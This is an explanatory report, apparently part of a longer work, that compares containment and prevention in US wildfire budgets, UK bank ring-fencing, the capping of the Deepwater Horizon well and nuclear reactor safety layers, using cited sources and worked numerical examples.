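The costs are not adjusted for inflation, and the treated areas exclude wildfires that the agencies counted as treatment because the burning did some good. The agencies also changed their reporting rules several times, so small differences mean little. Still, the treated area shrank by about a fifth between the first period and the third, while suppression costs rose by about three quarters. The treated area later recovered, reaching 5.9 million acres in 2023, before falling to 4.2 million in 2025. The Forest Service's controlled burning fell from 2.2 million acres to 1.2 million in 2025 alone.

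According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress provided about $4.1 billion for wildfire suppression and $650 million for the main fuel-reduction programs in fiscal year 2025. Some other programs also pay for fuel reduction, so the true gap is somewhat smaller. *U.S. Forest Service Wildfire Spending Accounts* (2026), by the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, covers only the Forest Service but uses broader categories. It lists roughly $35 billion for suppression and preparedness over ten years, compared with $7.7 billion for reducing risk.

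### How fires used to drain the thinning budget

Until the law changed, the Forest Service had to pay for a bad fire season out of its ordinary budget. Congress based the agency's suppression funding on the average cost of the previous ten years. Because costs were rising, this was often too little. When the money ran out, the agency took money from its other programs, including those that paid for thinning. This became known as fire borrowing.

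An overrun of $500 million, for example, is almost three times the Forest Service's regular fuel-reduction budget for 2026. Even if Congress later repaid the money, a crew that had planned a controlled burn for October might have missed the season. Over the longer term, as the ten-year average rose, suppression also took up more of a total budget that Congress capped. By the Forest Service's figures, fire's share of its budget grew from 16% in 1995 to more than 50% in 2015.

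Congress changed this in 2018 with a law described in Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Wildfire Suppression Operations Reserve Fund* (2026). Since fiscal year 2020, the Forest Service and the Department of the Interior, which manages other federal land, have been able to draw on a separate reserve once they have spent their ordinary suppression money. The reserve started at $2.25 billion, grows by $100 million a year, and doesn't count against the cap on other spending. Congress also froze the ordinary suppression amount it must provide at an older average, about $1 billion for the Forest Service, so rising costs no longer increase it.

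The firefighting reserve for bad years protects thinning money from emergencies but doesn't add to it. The Council of Western State Foresters' *USDA Forest Service Budget Highlights* lists the Forest Service's regular fuel-reduction budget as $207 million in 2023 and $177 million in 2026. Much of the extra money for this work was temporary funding from the infrastructure and climate laws of 2021 and 2022. Fuel reduction has no reserve of its own. The firefighting reserve expires at the end of fiscal year 2027, and without a replacement, fire borrowing could return.

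### Federal firefighting in 2026

The Trump administration wants to move all federal wildfire work into one Interior Department agency, the US Wildland Fire Service. The Department of the Interior (2025) asked Congress for $6.55 billion to fund it. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Congress Has Doubts About Trump Admin's New Wildfire Management Plans* reports that the department set up the agency shortly before the Senate approved a spending package with no money for it, then went ahead anyway. The new agency combines Interior's own fire crews. Heller (2026), in *Forest Service advances probe of Trump wildfire plan*, reports that Congress left the Forest Service's fire budget where it was and ordered a study of a full merger, for which the Forest Service is paying a consulting firm nearly $1.2 million.

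In the autumn, Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins, who oversees the Forest Service, said the administration was "full-bore ahead" with a reorganization that includes moving firefighting to the new agency, even though a federal judge had blocked the plan, according to Associated Press' *USDA pushes forward with Forest Service overhaul, wildfire role shift* (2026).

Both agencies now try to put out every new fire quickly, a policy called full suppression. Associated Press' *Full suppression* (2026) calls this a sharp reversal of a decades-long trend towards letting some fires burn to manage wild land. Officials say the policy protects firefighters and communities in an unusually hot and dry year. The Colorado Sun's *The Trump administration upended how we fight wildfires* (2026) reports that since 18 July the country had been at its highest level of firefighting readiness, yet some requests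 for crews and equipment went unanswered. A fuel break that needs firefighters can't do much good when none are available.

### How putting out small fires feeds large ones

A fire that burns through a forest every decade or so clears away dead wood and small trees. Putting it out creates a fuel feedback, because that material stays and the next fire has more to burn. Suppression also has a simpler selection effect. Crews can put out mild fires far more easily than extreme ones, so the fires that escape control tend to be extreme.

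Suppose 100 fires start in a region. Left alone, 95 mild ones would burn 1,000 acres each and five extreme ones would burn 10,000 acres each, for a total of 145,000 acres. Firefighters stop every mild fire at 10 acres but can't affect the extreme ones. The burned area falls by about two thirds, to 50,950 acres, but the extreme fires' share of it rises from 34% to 98%. The Forest Service's record is close to this example. According to *The fire suppression bias*, a summary of the research below, the agency stops nearly 99% of fires before they reach 300 acres, and the remaining 1% account for 98% of the area burned.

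Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024) measured this selection effect in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change* by simulating thousands of fires in North American forests. They gave each fire the same weather and fuel under every approach to firefighting, and repeated the comparison as the climate dried and as fuel built up.

| Simulated approach | Years for burned area to double as the climate dries | Years for burned area to double as fuel builds up |
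|---|---|---|
| No suppression | 39 | 94 |
| Maximum suppression | 14 | 19 |
| Fighting intense fires harder than mild ones | 44 | 133 |

Maximum suppression also made the average fire more severe, by about as much as a century of climate change would have without it. The last approach in the table would mean containing dangerous fires where possible while letting mild ones burn under supervision. It reduced the high-severity share of each fire by about 15%.

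Kreider and colleagues found that maximum suppression still kept the total area burned below what it would have been with no suppression, so part of the faster growth comes from starting at a lower level. They used a simulation because people have left every fire alone in almost no forests, which also makes the result hard to test. An earlier simulation of Mediterranean landscapes was more favorable to firefighting, with strong active suppression cutting the area burned by up to 89% (*How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes*).

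The fuel feedback also depends on the vegetation. Syphard and colleagues say people have often wrongly applied it to chaparral, where fires now come more often than they naturally would and repeated burning can replace the native shrubs with grass.

Where the feedback does hold, each fire an agency puts out today adds to the harm from a later one. An official who lets a fire burn takes the blame at once if it escapes, while the benefit may come years later, when someone else is in charge. Voters tend to reward disaster relief more than preparation, so politicians have little reason to change these incentives.

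### Obstacles other than money

A larger budget wouldn't remove every obstacle to fuel treatment. A large project on federal land usually needs an environmental review, and the agency must also check for harm to endangered species. These reviews can delay useful work, but they can also prevent ecological damage. In chaparral, for example, making a fuel break usually destroys the native plants, so a review may rightly lead to a smaller break or none.

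Controlled burns need weather that is dry enough for the fire to burn and calm enough to keep it under control. They also produce smoke that the neighbors will notice, while the larger fire they are meant to prevent might never happen. Strabo and colleagues cite evidence that these burns usually give off far less smoke than the wildfires they help to avoid. But the people who breathe smoke from the burn aren't always the ones who would have breathed it from the wildfire.

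Fuel breaks also need upkeep because plants grow back, so a manager who makes new breaks every year has more to maintain each time. In the southern California study, between a quarter and half of the older fuel-break area met no fire in 28 years. An unmaintained break may still appear on the map as protection even though crews can no longer get through it.

Fire also crosses property lines, so a landowner who does nothing may still benefit when a neighbor thins trees. If a federal fuel break ends at a private boundary, the agency can offer the owner help or money to extend it, but usually can't require the owner to do so.

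The Forest Service doesn't always spend the money it has where it would do the most good. Taxpayers for Common Sense cites a 2024 inspector general's report which found that the agency had passed over some projects that scored better on its own criteria. The agency had also counted some acres several times when it treated the same place in different ways. Managers who need to report many acres have a reason to choose land that is cheap and easy to treat over more difficult land near a town.

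## Bank ring-fencing in the United Kingdom

Since 2019, British law has required the largest banks to keep ordinary customers' deposits in a separate company from most of their investment banking, including securities trading. This ring-fencing is containment because it limits who suffers from trading losses without making those losses less likely. Banks ring-fence because Parliament required it, and in 2026 the government set out plans to loosen the requirement.

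### How trading losses reached the public in 2008

A bank's capital is the amount by which its assets exceed its debts. Losses reduce capital, and once it is gone, further losses leave the bank unable to repay all its debts. Before ring-fencing, a large British bank could take deposits and trade securities in the same company, so trading losses could use up the capital that protected depositors.

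Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), then one of the largest banks in the world, held complex securities tied to American mortgages, and their value collapsed in 2007 and 2008. The losses used up capital that also protected depositors, and other lenders became unwilling to fund the bank. By October 2008, RBS was close to running out of cash. If the government had let it fail, millions of people and businesses could have lost access to their accounts. Instead, the government put £45.5 billion into RBS, and depositors lost nothing. The government sold its last shares in 2025, at an overall loss to taxpayers of about £10 billion.

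Ring-fencing would have done less for two other British banks that failed in the same crisis. Northern Rock was a mortgage lender that relied on short-term borrowing from financial markets, and HBOS lost heavily on loans to businesses, many of them in property. Ring-fenced banks can still make mortgage and business loans.

### How the fence works

Five banking groups have ring-fenced banks: Barclays, HSBC, Santander, NatWest and Lloyds. According to HM Treasury's review *Safeguarding Stability, Enabling Growth* (May 2026), a ring-fenced bank must be legally and operationally independent of the rest of its group. It has its own capital and board. It takes deposits from households and small businesses and can lend to them, but it can't trade for its own profit or, with some exceptions, lend to other financial institutions. It can deal with its group's investment bank only on the terms it would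 offer an unrelated company.

Suppose a bank has £60 billion in loans to households and small businesses and £40 billion in trading assets. The table shows what happens when it loses £8 billion on trading, first as a single company and then as two.

| | Combined bank | Ring-fenced retail bank | Separate investment bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | £60 billion | £60 billion | – |
| Trading assets | £40 billion | – | £40 billion |
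| Deposits | £56 billion | £56 billion | – |
| Other borrowing | £38 billion | – | £38 billion |
| Capital before the loss | £6 billion | £4 billion | £2 billion |
| Capital after the loss | −£2 billion | £4 billion | −£6 billion |

Without a ring-fence, the combined bank is insolvent, and its depositors and other lenders are at risk. With a ring-fence, the investment bank fails, but the retail bank keeps all its capital and can stay open. The investment bank's lenders, who chose to fund trading, bear the £6 billion shortfall.

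Limiting dealings within the group matters as much as separating the companies. If the retail bank had provided £10 billion of the investment bank's borrowing, it would have lost about £1.6 billion, equal to 40% of its own capital.

Separation also leaves each company with less capital to draw on, which is a disadvantage. The combined bank would remain solvent after a £3 billion trading loss, but the separate investment bank would fail. The combined bank would also survive a £5 billion loss on household loans, but the separate retail bank would fail unless the rest of the group put in more capital. Ring-fencing can therefore make some failures more likely while limiting how far they spread.

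### From the Vickers commission to 2025

The Independent Commission on Banking, led by the economist John Vickers, recommended ring-fencing in 2011. Parliament made it law in 2013 and gave regulators the power to split up a banking group that tried to get around it. A parliamentary commission had asked for that power because it expected banks to test the limits of the rules and lobby against them. The rules took full effect on 1 January 2019, more than ten years after the financial crisis, and covered banks with over £25 billion in retail deposits.

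The 2013 Act also required an independent review. Keith Skeoch, a former investment executive, led the panel, which reported in 2022 that ring-fencing had made the major retail banks more resilient and easier to supervise. It recommended keeping the fence but making the rules more flexible. According to *Financial Services and Markets Bill* (Stockwood, 2026), a Treasury minister's letter to another member of the House of Lords, one problem the panel found was that geographic restrictions had limited banks' ability to serve British customers who operated abroad.

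In February 2025 the government raised the deposit threshold by 40%, to £35 billion, and exempted some mainly retail banks that did little trading. Part of the increase only kept pace with growth in deposits. The government will review the threshold every three years.

### Why banks didn't do this themselves

Deposits cost banks less than wholesale funding, which is money borrowed from financial markets. HM Treasury cites research that put the difference for ring-fenced banks at about 0.7 percentage points between 2010 and 2019. At that rate, a banking group that funded £10 billion of trading with deposits instead of wholesale funding would save about £70 million a year. In a later consultation, the Treasury said it had received evidence suggesting the gap might be considerably wider.

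A bank that voluntarily set up a ring-fence would have given up this saving while its competitors kept it. It would have gained little in return if it expected the government to rescue it in a crisis, because the public would bear much of the loss. Deciding not to ring-fence could therefore make sense for the bank even if it was underinvestment from society's point of view.

Critics say ring-fencing now costs too much. In a July 2026 House of Lords debate, the Conservative opposition said the Skeoch review had estimated the cost to British banks at about £1.5 billion a year (Westminster Brief, *Financial Services and Markets Bill*, 2026). Banking groups have to run several companies with duplicate management, and their investment banks pay more for funding.

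Some of that £1.5 billion is a cost to banks but not to society. If an investment bank could borrow cheaply only because lenders expected a government rescue, removing the discount shifts a risk from taxpayers to the bank. Households may also benefit when deposits that used to fund trading fund mortgages instead.

### Evidence on lending and risk

In the 2020 Bank of England working paper *Separating retail and investment banking*, Matthieu Chavaz and David Elliott studied how ring-fencing changed bank lending. They found evidence that large banking groups shifted towards mortgages and away from services for large companies, such as credit lines, because the groups could no longer fund investment banking with retail deposits. Household borrowing became cheaper, and they found no sign that the large banks had lowered their lending standards.

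After ring-fencing, mortgage lending became more concentrated in the large banks, and smaller banks responded to the competition by taking more risk. Riskier loans make a small bank more likely to fail, so ring-fencing may have reduced the harm from some bank failures while making others more likely. Less of the cheap deposit funding also reached large companies.

This research shows how ring-fencing affected lending, but not whether it would contain a crisis. No British group's investment bank has failed since 2019. The Skeoch panel found greater resilience, but ring-fencing's contribution is hard to isolate because regulators also raised capital requirements and improved their plans for failing banks over the same period.

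### The reforms of 2026

The May review proposed keeping the ring-fence but allowing more activities inside it. In July the government published the details in a consultation with the same title, HM Treasury's *Safeguarding Stability, Enabling Growth* (2026). It covers everything in the table below except shared services, which are the responsibility of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks.

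| Area | Proposed change | Remaining safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Activities otherwise banned | Permit them up to 10% of credit-risk-weighted assets | Banks must publish how they use the allowance |
| Derivatives (contracts that customers use to manage risks such as exchange rates) | Permit a much wider range, some with longer terms | Only for customers or the bank's own risk management |
| Financial institutions | Permit lending to some retail investment funds and to vehicles that finance small businesses | Most other institutions stay off limits outside the allowance |
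| Shared services | Delete the rule against sharing them across the fence, along with two related rules | General rules on keeping services running when a bank fails |
| Pension surpluses | Permit one-off transfers to schemes elsewhere in the group | The ring-fenced bank can't take on continuing liabilities |

Risk-weighted assets count each loan according to its risk, so a £100 million loan with a 50% weight counts as £50 million. The government calls the first item in the table the New Growth Allowance and says it could make up to £80 billion in financing available. At present, a growing company that needs a product the ring-fenced bank can't sell has to move to the group's investment bank, where funding costs more, or find another lender.

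Suppose the example retail bank's £60 billion in loans counts as £30 billion of risk-weighted assets. Its allowance would be about £3.3 billion, which is slightly more than 10% of £30 billion because the new activities also count towards the total. If the bank put the whole allowance into assets with a risk weight of 100% and lost 20% of their value, the same proportion as the trading loss, it would lose about £670 million. That is a sixth of its capital, so this version of the ring-fence would still protect the bank.

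The Treasury proposes to measure the 10% allowance as an average of quarterly figures over three years, so a bank could exceed 10% in some quarters. A bank that had used none of its allowance for nine quarters could go to about four times the limit for the next three and still comply. It would probably need more capital to do so, and separate caps on market risk would restrict some of the activity, although the Treasury has asked whether those caps should change.

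Regulation Tomorrow (2026), a law firm's blog, lists data processing, information technology and back-office work among the services that groups could share. Sharing them would save money, but if the company that runs the computers fails, the retail bank may be unable to make payments even if it is solvent. To manage this risk, the PRA proposes to rely on its general rules, which require banks to plan how they would keep critical services running.

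The government rejected the change that would have weakened the ring-fence most. Some banks wanted to move surplus deposits to their investment banks without holding capital against the risk, but others worried that this would undermine depositors' confidence. The Treasury decided that the change would make retail and investment banks more dependent on each other and make it harder to keep basic services running if a bank failed.

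### Progress of the legislation

The accompanying Financial Services and Markets Bill had its first reading in the House of Lords on 19 May, as A&O Shearman's *UK Financial Services and Markets Bill* (2026) reports. It would move much of the detail from statute into PRA rules and let the PRA drop ring-fencing rules where other rules already serve the same purpose. Regulators could then adjust ring-fencing without a new Act, but they could also weaken it with less public attention.

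The Bill reached the House of Commons on 15 September and was still there on 27 November, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill* (2026). The government plans further legislation in 2027, after the Bill has passed, to introduce the allowance and the other changes it consulted on.

Rachel Reeves promised as Chancellor to uphold ring-fencing, but she had left the post by September (Hansard, *UK Financial Services*, 2026). John Healey, the current Chancellor, sponsors the Bill in the Commons, so the change of minister hasn't ended the plan. In his autumn Budget he temporarily raised the surcharge on banks to 6% (Law360, *UK Gov't To Temporarily Raise Bank Surcharge To 6%*), but this tax decision isn't evidence of whether he wants a stronger or weaker fence.

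### Whether resolution powers can replace the fence

The best argument against ring-fencing is that the Bank of England now has another way to protect depositors. It can take control of a failing bank, cancel the existing shares and turn some of the bank's debt into new ones. This form of resolution makes investors, rather than taxpayers, pay for the rescue. Large banks must issue enough debt suitable for this conversion in advance.

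In the example, the combined bank has £38 billion in other borrowing, and the Bank of England could convert £8 billion of it into shares. This would raise the combined bank's capital from −£2 billion to £6 billion. Even without a ring-fence, the bank could then open on Monday with its deposits intact and without using public money.

Lord Tunnicliffe, a Labour peer who had welcomed the Vickers plan, has changed his mind for this reason. In Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill Debate* (2026), he argues that resolution gives the same protection as ring-fencing and covers all banks, not only the ring-fenced ones. He says resolution takes years to prepare but about 60 hours, over a weekend, to carry out.

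The Conservatives go further and promise to repeal ring-fencing. They point out that other major financial centres have no equivalent, and that banks now face stricter capital and liquidity requirements. They also cite the Skeoch panel's finding that resolution, not ring-fencing, had reduced the expectation of government rescues. The panel nevertheless opposed abolition, as a peer pointed out in the same debate.

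Defenders of ring-fencing can answer that the authorities have never used these powers on a British bank close to the size of RBS. In March 2023, the Bank of England used them to sell the British arm of Silicon Valley Bank to HSBC for £1, but that was a small bank with a willing buyer. That month, the Swiss authorities had a resolution plan for Credit Suisse but instead arranged a takeover by UBS with public guarantees. In a general crisis, several large banks might need rescuing on the same weekend, and their bondholders might be in financial trouble too.

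A ring-fence doesn't depend on officials making the right decisions over a weekend, since the retail bank already has its own capital. It can also make resolution easier, because the authorities don't have to separate deposits from trading positions. For these reasons the Treasury treats ring-fencing and resolution as complementary, although Stockwood accepts that they partly duplicate each other.

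Whether the fence is worth its cost depends heavily on how reliable resolution is. Suppose that a large trading loss would cause a crisis once every 50 years, costing society £300 billion, and that ring-fencing would halve the harm. The fence would save £3 billion a year on average, twice the £1.5 billion that critics say it costs. But if resolution would prevent nine out of ten such crises, the fence would save only £300 million a year. With these figures, the fence is worth keeping only if resolution would fail at least half the time.

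That threshold falls if the crisis would be more expensive or if the true cost of ring-fencing to society is less than £1.5 billion. Someone who thinks resolution is 90% reliable could still favor ring-fencing if it cost society less than £300 million a year. Nobody has a good estimate of that reliability, and a long period without a large failure can't provide one.

Resolution powers and the debt that supports them are also forms of containment, since regulators put them in place before a failure. Replacing ring-fencing with resolution would therefore mean relying on one form of containment instead of two, rather than abandoning containment for prevention.

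### Loosening as the crisis recedes

Defenders also worry that governments weaken protections as people forget why those protections exist. In a July 2025 House of Lords debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services Reform Debate* (2025), a peer warned against returning to the light regulation that had made the financial sector rich. The peer said that when the crash came, leading financiers were "pretty much untouched" and ordinary people suffered.

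The timing fits this worry. The government raised the threshold six years after the rules took full effect and proposed wider permissions the next year, and the opposition now wants full repeal. The incentives also favor loosening, because banks and their customers can see the cost of ring-fencing every year, while its main benefit would come in a crisis that may be decades away, under a different government.

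But a rule can also become less useful because other rules have improved. Resolution powers have developed considerably since 2011, and the Skeoch panel recommended aligning ring-fencing with them. Dropping a rule that duplicates another isn't neglect if the remaining rule works.

The growth allowance is harder to explain this way, because the government justifies it mainly by businesses' need for more financing. The Treasury says the size of the allowance reflects funding gaps for growing companies and infrastructure and is consistent with protecting basic banking services. It hasn't published an estimate of how much the allowance would add to the expected loss from a crisis, but it plans to publish an impact assessment with the final legislation that covers financial stability, among other things. Until then, outsiders can't tell whether the extra lending would justify the reduction in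 safety.

Regulators are also loosening preventive requirements. On 26 November 2026, the Bank of England proposed reducing major banks' requirements for Tier 1 capital, which absorbs losses first, by about 0.5% of risk-weighted assets (Morningstar's *Bank of England Proposes Cut to U.K. Bank Capital Requirements* (2026)). The retail bank in the example could hold £150 million less Tier 1 capital. Capital mainly makes failure less likely, because a bank with more of it can take larger losses before it becomes insolvent.

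The average requirement would then match the Bank of England's benchmark of about 13%, which it had lowered from about 14% the year before. The Bank also warned that cutting capital requirements much further would put financial stability at risk. Because both kinds of protection are being relaxed, the changes to ring-fencing look more like part of a general loosening of bank regulation than a particular neglect of containment.

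## Capping a deep-sea oil well: Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, a BP well called Macondo blew out beneath the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, 49 miles off Louisiana. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed for 87 days. Oil companies in the Gulf of Mexico had no equipment ready to cap a deep-sea well. Parliament made British banks ring-fence, but no comparable rule made the oil companies keep such equipment.

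### The blowout preventer

Drilling crews hold back oil and gas with heavy mud inside the well and with steel pipe and cement around it. If these fail, the crew can close the blowout preventer, a stack of giant valves on top of the well. According to *Stopping the Spill*, a staff paper of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, the blowout preventer at the Macondo well was 53 feet tall and stood on the seabed under 5,000 feet of water. It had two rubber rings that could squeeze shut around the drill pipe and five pairs of steel jaws called rams. Only one pair, the blind shear ram, could cut through the pipe and close the well completely.

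A blowout preventer is prevention if the failure is oil escaping into the sea, but it could be called containment if the failure is the earlier loss of control inside the well. By the second definition, the industry bought containment for every deep-sea well. Either way, the industry had little in reserve for when the device didn't work. The only proven remedy was a relief well, a second well that meets the first deep underground so that engineers can plug the original with cement. A BP executive expected that to take about 100 days.

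### Eighty-seven days

BP first tried to close the blowout preventer with underwater robots. The rig's owner, Transocean, had changed the device's plumbing without properly recording the change, so a control panel operated the wrong ram. Engineers took nearly ten days to discover this. By 7 May BP had almost given up on this approach.

That day, crews tried to place a 98-ton steel dome over the larger leak and pipe the oil to a ship. Gas from the well met cold seawater and formed an icy slush, which blocked the dome and made it float up towards the ships. On 16 May BP pushed a four-inch tube into the broken pipe. It collected roughly 22,000 barrels in nine days, about as much as the well released in nine hours.

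From 26 to 28 May, BP tried a "top kill", pumping heavy mud into the well to force the oil back down. It also injected golf balls and pieces of tire to block the flow. BP's head of engineering later said that the mud was unlikely to work against more than 15,000 barrels a day. The government's estimate was 5,000 when the operation began, but the real flow was closer to 60,000.

BP had planned to put a second blowout preventer on top of the first if the top kill failed. When it did fail, BP concluded that the mud had probably escaped through damaged pressure-relief disks in the well's steel lining. If so, closing the well at the top could push oil out through the sides and up through the seabed, where stopping it would be nearly impossible. BP and the government dropped the idea of closing the well and turned to collecting the oil. Several government scientists later thought the flow had been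 too strong for the mud.

A looser cap, fitted on 3 June, soon sent almost 15,000 barrels a day to a ship. From 16 June another vessel burned up to 10,000 more a day. BP also prepared a capping stack, essentially a small blowout preventer that bolts onto the failed one. Its engineers had discussed a tight-fitting cap within a week of the blowout, but detailed planning began only in mid-June. Robots installed the stack between 10 and 12 July, and BP closed it on 15 July.

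The pressure inside the well then rose less than expected, and the government's scientific advisers wanted to reopen it in case it was leaking underground. Overnight, Paul Hsieh of the US Geological Survey built a model from a cell phone photograph of the pressure readings and showed that a partly emptied reservoir could explain the low pressure. The cap stayed shut. BP plugged the well with cement in August, then cemented it again deep underground through the relief well. The government declared it dead on 19 September, 152 days after the blowout.

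### What a ready cap could have saved

The cap that BP developed during the spill was response. If it had been waiting in a port, with a crew trained to fit it, it would have been containment. The official estimate is that 4.9 million barrels left the well in 87 days:

4,900,000 ÷ 87 ≈ 56,300 barrels a day

A cap that closed the well after 21 days would have limited the total release to about 1.2 million barrels. BP told the Commission that the official estimate was 20% to 50% too high. In January 2015, federal judge Carl Barbier put the total at 4.0 million barrels.

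| Well closed after | Oil released, official estimate | Oil released, court's figure |
|---|---|---|
| 21 days | 1.2 million barrels | 1.0 million barrels |
| 45 days | 2.5 million barrels | 2.1 million barrels |
| 87 days | 4.9 million barrels | 4.0 million barrels |

BP captured or burned about 800,000 barrels of this oil at the well, so 4.1 million barrels polluted the Gulf by the official estimate and 3.2 million by the court's. BP had collected no significant amount by day 21, so a cap then would have reduced the pollution by about 70% on either figure.

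Twenty-one days is optimistic, though. Day 21 was 11 May, only four days after BP gave up on the blowout preventer. Engineers would still have had to decide whether the well could withstand being closed, and its one pressure gauge could be wrong by 400 pounds per square inch either way. A BP contractor told the Commission's staff that companies designing a well didn't normally consider what would happen if they lost control of it. BP had installed the relief disks to protect the well during ordinary production, and doubts about them later delayed the capping. A ready cap would have been much more useful on a well designed to be capped.

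### Research spending after Exxon Valdez

After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, companies and Congress promised better preparation. *Response/Clean-Up Technology Research & Development and the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill*, by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, examines what they then spent on research into cleaning up oil. It does not cover research into capping wells.

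ExxonMobil gave the Commission's staff the closest thing to a figure for containment, about $60 million over 20 years for containment and clean-up technology together, or $3 million a year. Its research budget in 2009 was $1.05 billion, so capping can't have received more than a tiny share. Shell estimated $5 million a year for spill research, including payments to outside groups. Chevron said it generally did no spill-response research of its own, and BP and ConocoPhillips kept no separate figures.

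The oil industry paid for clean-up crews and ships through the Marine Spill Response Corporation, which it created after the Exxon Valdez spill. Its contributions averaged $70 million to $75 million a year between 2000 and 2008. But the corporation ended its research program after five years, and the value of its equipment fell from about $325 million to $113 million. Congress also provided an average of only about $10 million a year for oil spill research, although it had authorized $28 million a year.

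At a June 2010 hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Drilling Down on America's Energy Future* (2013), chairman Edward Markey said that the five largest oil companies had spent $39 billion exploring for oil and gas over three years. He said they had spent an average of $20 million a year on research into safety, accident prevention and spill response. Even if he meant $20 million for each company, the total of $100 million a year was less than 1% of the $13 billion a year they spent on exploration.

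Markey's figure combines prevention with response, so it isn't evidence that the companies favored prevention. It also compares research spending with the full cost of exploration, although most money for preventing blowouts goes into steel, cement and equipment for each well. Another congressman, Jay Inslee, said BP had reported spending $10 million in one year on research into offshore safety, so research spending on prevention was small too.

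The executives' testimony is better evidence that the companies preferred prevention. Rex Tillerson, then head of ExxonMobil, said of large spills that "we are not well equipped to deal with them", and that this was why the companies emphasized preventing them. Chevron's chief executive also said his company emphasized prevention. Tillerson argued correctly that no equipment could guarantee that a spill would do no damage, but a cap that prevents only some of the damage can still be worth buying.

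The companies' emergency plans were little help. BP's plan for a blowout that the operator couldn't shut off was to "assemble a team of technical experts", and ExxonMobil's used the same words. Four of the five companies' plans covered the protection of walruses, which don't live in the Gulf. Tillerson replied that the plans looked alike because the companies shared the same ships and equipment. Sharing was sensible, but the shared ships and equipment didn't include a cap for a deep-sea well.

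### The $75 million limit

The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 set a limit of $75 million per accident on an offshore well operator's liability for economic losses and damage to nature. The limit didn't cover the cost of removing the oil, and it didn't apply if the operator had been grossly negligent. BP promised early on to pay all legitimate claims, even above the limit. By 2018 it put the total cost of the disaster at about $65 billion, including clean-up, fines and settlements.

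The limit never covered fines or clean-up, so most of the gap between $75 million and $65 billion isn't due to it. But a company relying on the limit would have saved nothing on damages by reducing a spill from four million barrels to one million, since the damages from either would have exceeded $75 million. Pollution fines, however, could rise with every barrel spilled, which gave BP a financial reason to want the well capped quickly.

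BP could at least afford the bill, whereas a smaller company might have gone bankrupt and left others to pay. A contractor said that if BP's team couldn't jump the line at a machine shop, "they bought the machine shop", and a smaller company could hardly have matched that response.

### Shared equipment

On 21 July 2010, six days after BP closed the well, ExxonMobil, Chevron, Shell and ConocoPhillips announced a non-profit, the Marine Well Containment Company, to build and run a rapid capping system for the Gulf. They committed $1 billion to it, and a first version of the system was ready in February 2011. Other operators arranged to use equipment from Helix, whose vessels had collected and burned oil at Macondo.

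The companies also needed permission to drill again. After the blowout the government had suspended deepwater drilling, which idled 33 rigs. Tillerson put the cost of a typical deepwater operation at about $1 million a day, so a month's delay for all 33 would have cost about as much as the new system. In November 2010 regulators began requiring operators to show that they could quickly deploy equipment to contain a blowout. At the end of February 2011, regulators approved the first new well of the kind the government had suspended.

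A 2016 federal rule required access to capping equipment, and revisions in 2019 and 2023 kept that requirement. The limit on damages also remained, though regulators had raised it to about $168 million by 2023, largely to keep up with inflation.

The speed of this change suggests earlier neglect, because a capping stack uses much the same technology as a blowout preventer. But the companies had also learned that such a disaster could happen. Whether they should have bought the system earlier depends on how likely a disaster had seemed. Tillerson said blowout preventers had worked well on 14,000 wells, which suggests a rough rate of one disaster per 14,000 wells. If a fast cap would have saved $20 billion of BP's $65 billion, having one ready was worth about $1.4 million per well. A $1 billion system would then pay for itself after 700 wells, not counting its running costs.

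If 33 rigs each drilled three wells a year, that would take about seven years. A company with three rigs would need 78 years. As with Cloudflare's tool for staged changes, an investment that no single user could justify was worthwhile when several shared it. But one accident is weak evidence for estimating a probability. If the true chance was one in 140,000, even the shared system would take 70 years to pay off for the companies, though counting all the harm to fishermen, beaches and wildlife would shorten that.

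Other containment was clearly too expensive. One congressman asked why companies didn't drill a relief well alongside every new well, at a reported cost of $100 million each. If one well in 14,000 causes a $65 billion disaster, the expected loss is only about $4.6 million per well. Rex Tillerson, then ExxonMobil's chief executive, said the relief well could also blow out during drilling.

### Whether prevention was neglected too

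BP's prevention was also poor. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill concluded in its final recommendations that the blowout was preventable and that investment in "safety, containment, and response" had failed to keep up with the move into deep water. Tillerson told Congress that ExxonMobil would have used a different well design and cement, tested the cement before removing the heavy mud, and locked the seal at the top of the well, none of which needed new technology.

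There is some evidence that the industry neglected rare disasters in general. One member of Congress said there had been no major accident in US offshore waters for 50 years. Such a record would have made extra protection of any kind look unnecessary. The Commission blamed a "culture of complacency" in both industry and government.

The industry had equipment and recommended practices for prevention, and BP's rivals said BP had departed from them. The rivals had an interest in blaming BP, and the Commission thought the mistakes cast doubt on safety across the industry. But there was no established practice for containment, and none of the companies drilling in deep water had a cap ready, not even those that said they would have drilled the well more safely.

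## Nuclear reactors: measures for after the core has melted

Unlike deepwater oil companies, nuclear operators have paid for expensive containment for decades, because regulators required it. Most power reactors stand inside a thick steel or concrete building designed to hold in radioactive material if the core melts. US design rules have required one since 1971. The industry is therefore a major exception to the claim that organizations neglect containment, although Japan's requirements did not cover everything operators would need at Fukushima in 2011.

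### Five layers

Reactor fuel keeps giving off heat after the reactor shuts down. If cooling fails, the water around the fuel boils away and the fuel melts. Its hot metal casing also reacts with steam to make hydrogen, which can explode.

Engineers protect against nuclear accidents in layers, an approach called defense in depth. The *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013), by TEPCO, the company that ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant, lists five layers. In the table, the failure is a melted core.

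| Layer | Example | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid faults | Sound design and maintenance | Prevention |
| Stop a fault from growing | Automatic shutdown | Prevention |
| Keep the core from melting | Emergency cooling, backup generators | Prevention |
| Limit the harm from a melted core | Containment building, vents, filters | Containment |
| Protect people outside the plant | Evacuation plans | Containment |

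The fourth layer worked at Three Mile Island in 1979. Much of the core melted and hydrogen burned inside the containment building, but very little radioactive material escaped.

A containment building can burst if steam and gas build up inside it. A vent lets operators release some of the gas. In many boiling-water reactors, the gas can first bubble through a large pool of water, which traps part of the radioactive material. A filter on the vent can trap most of the rest.

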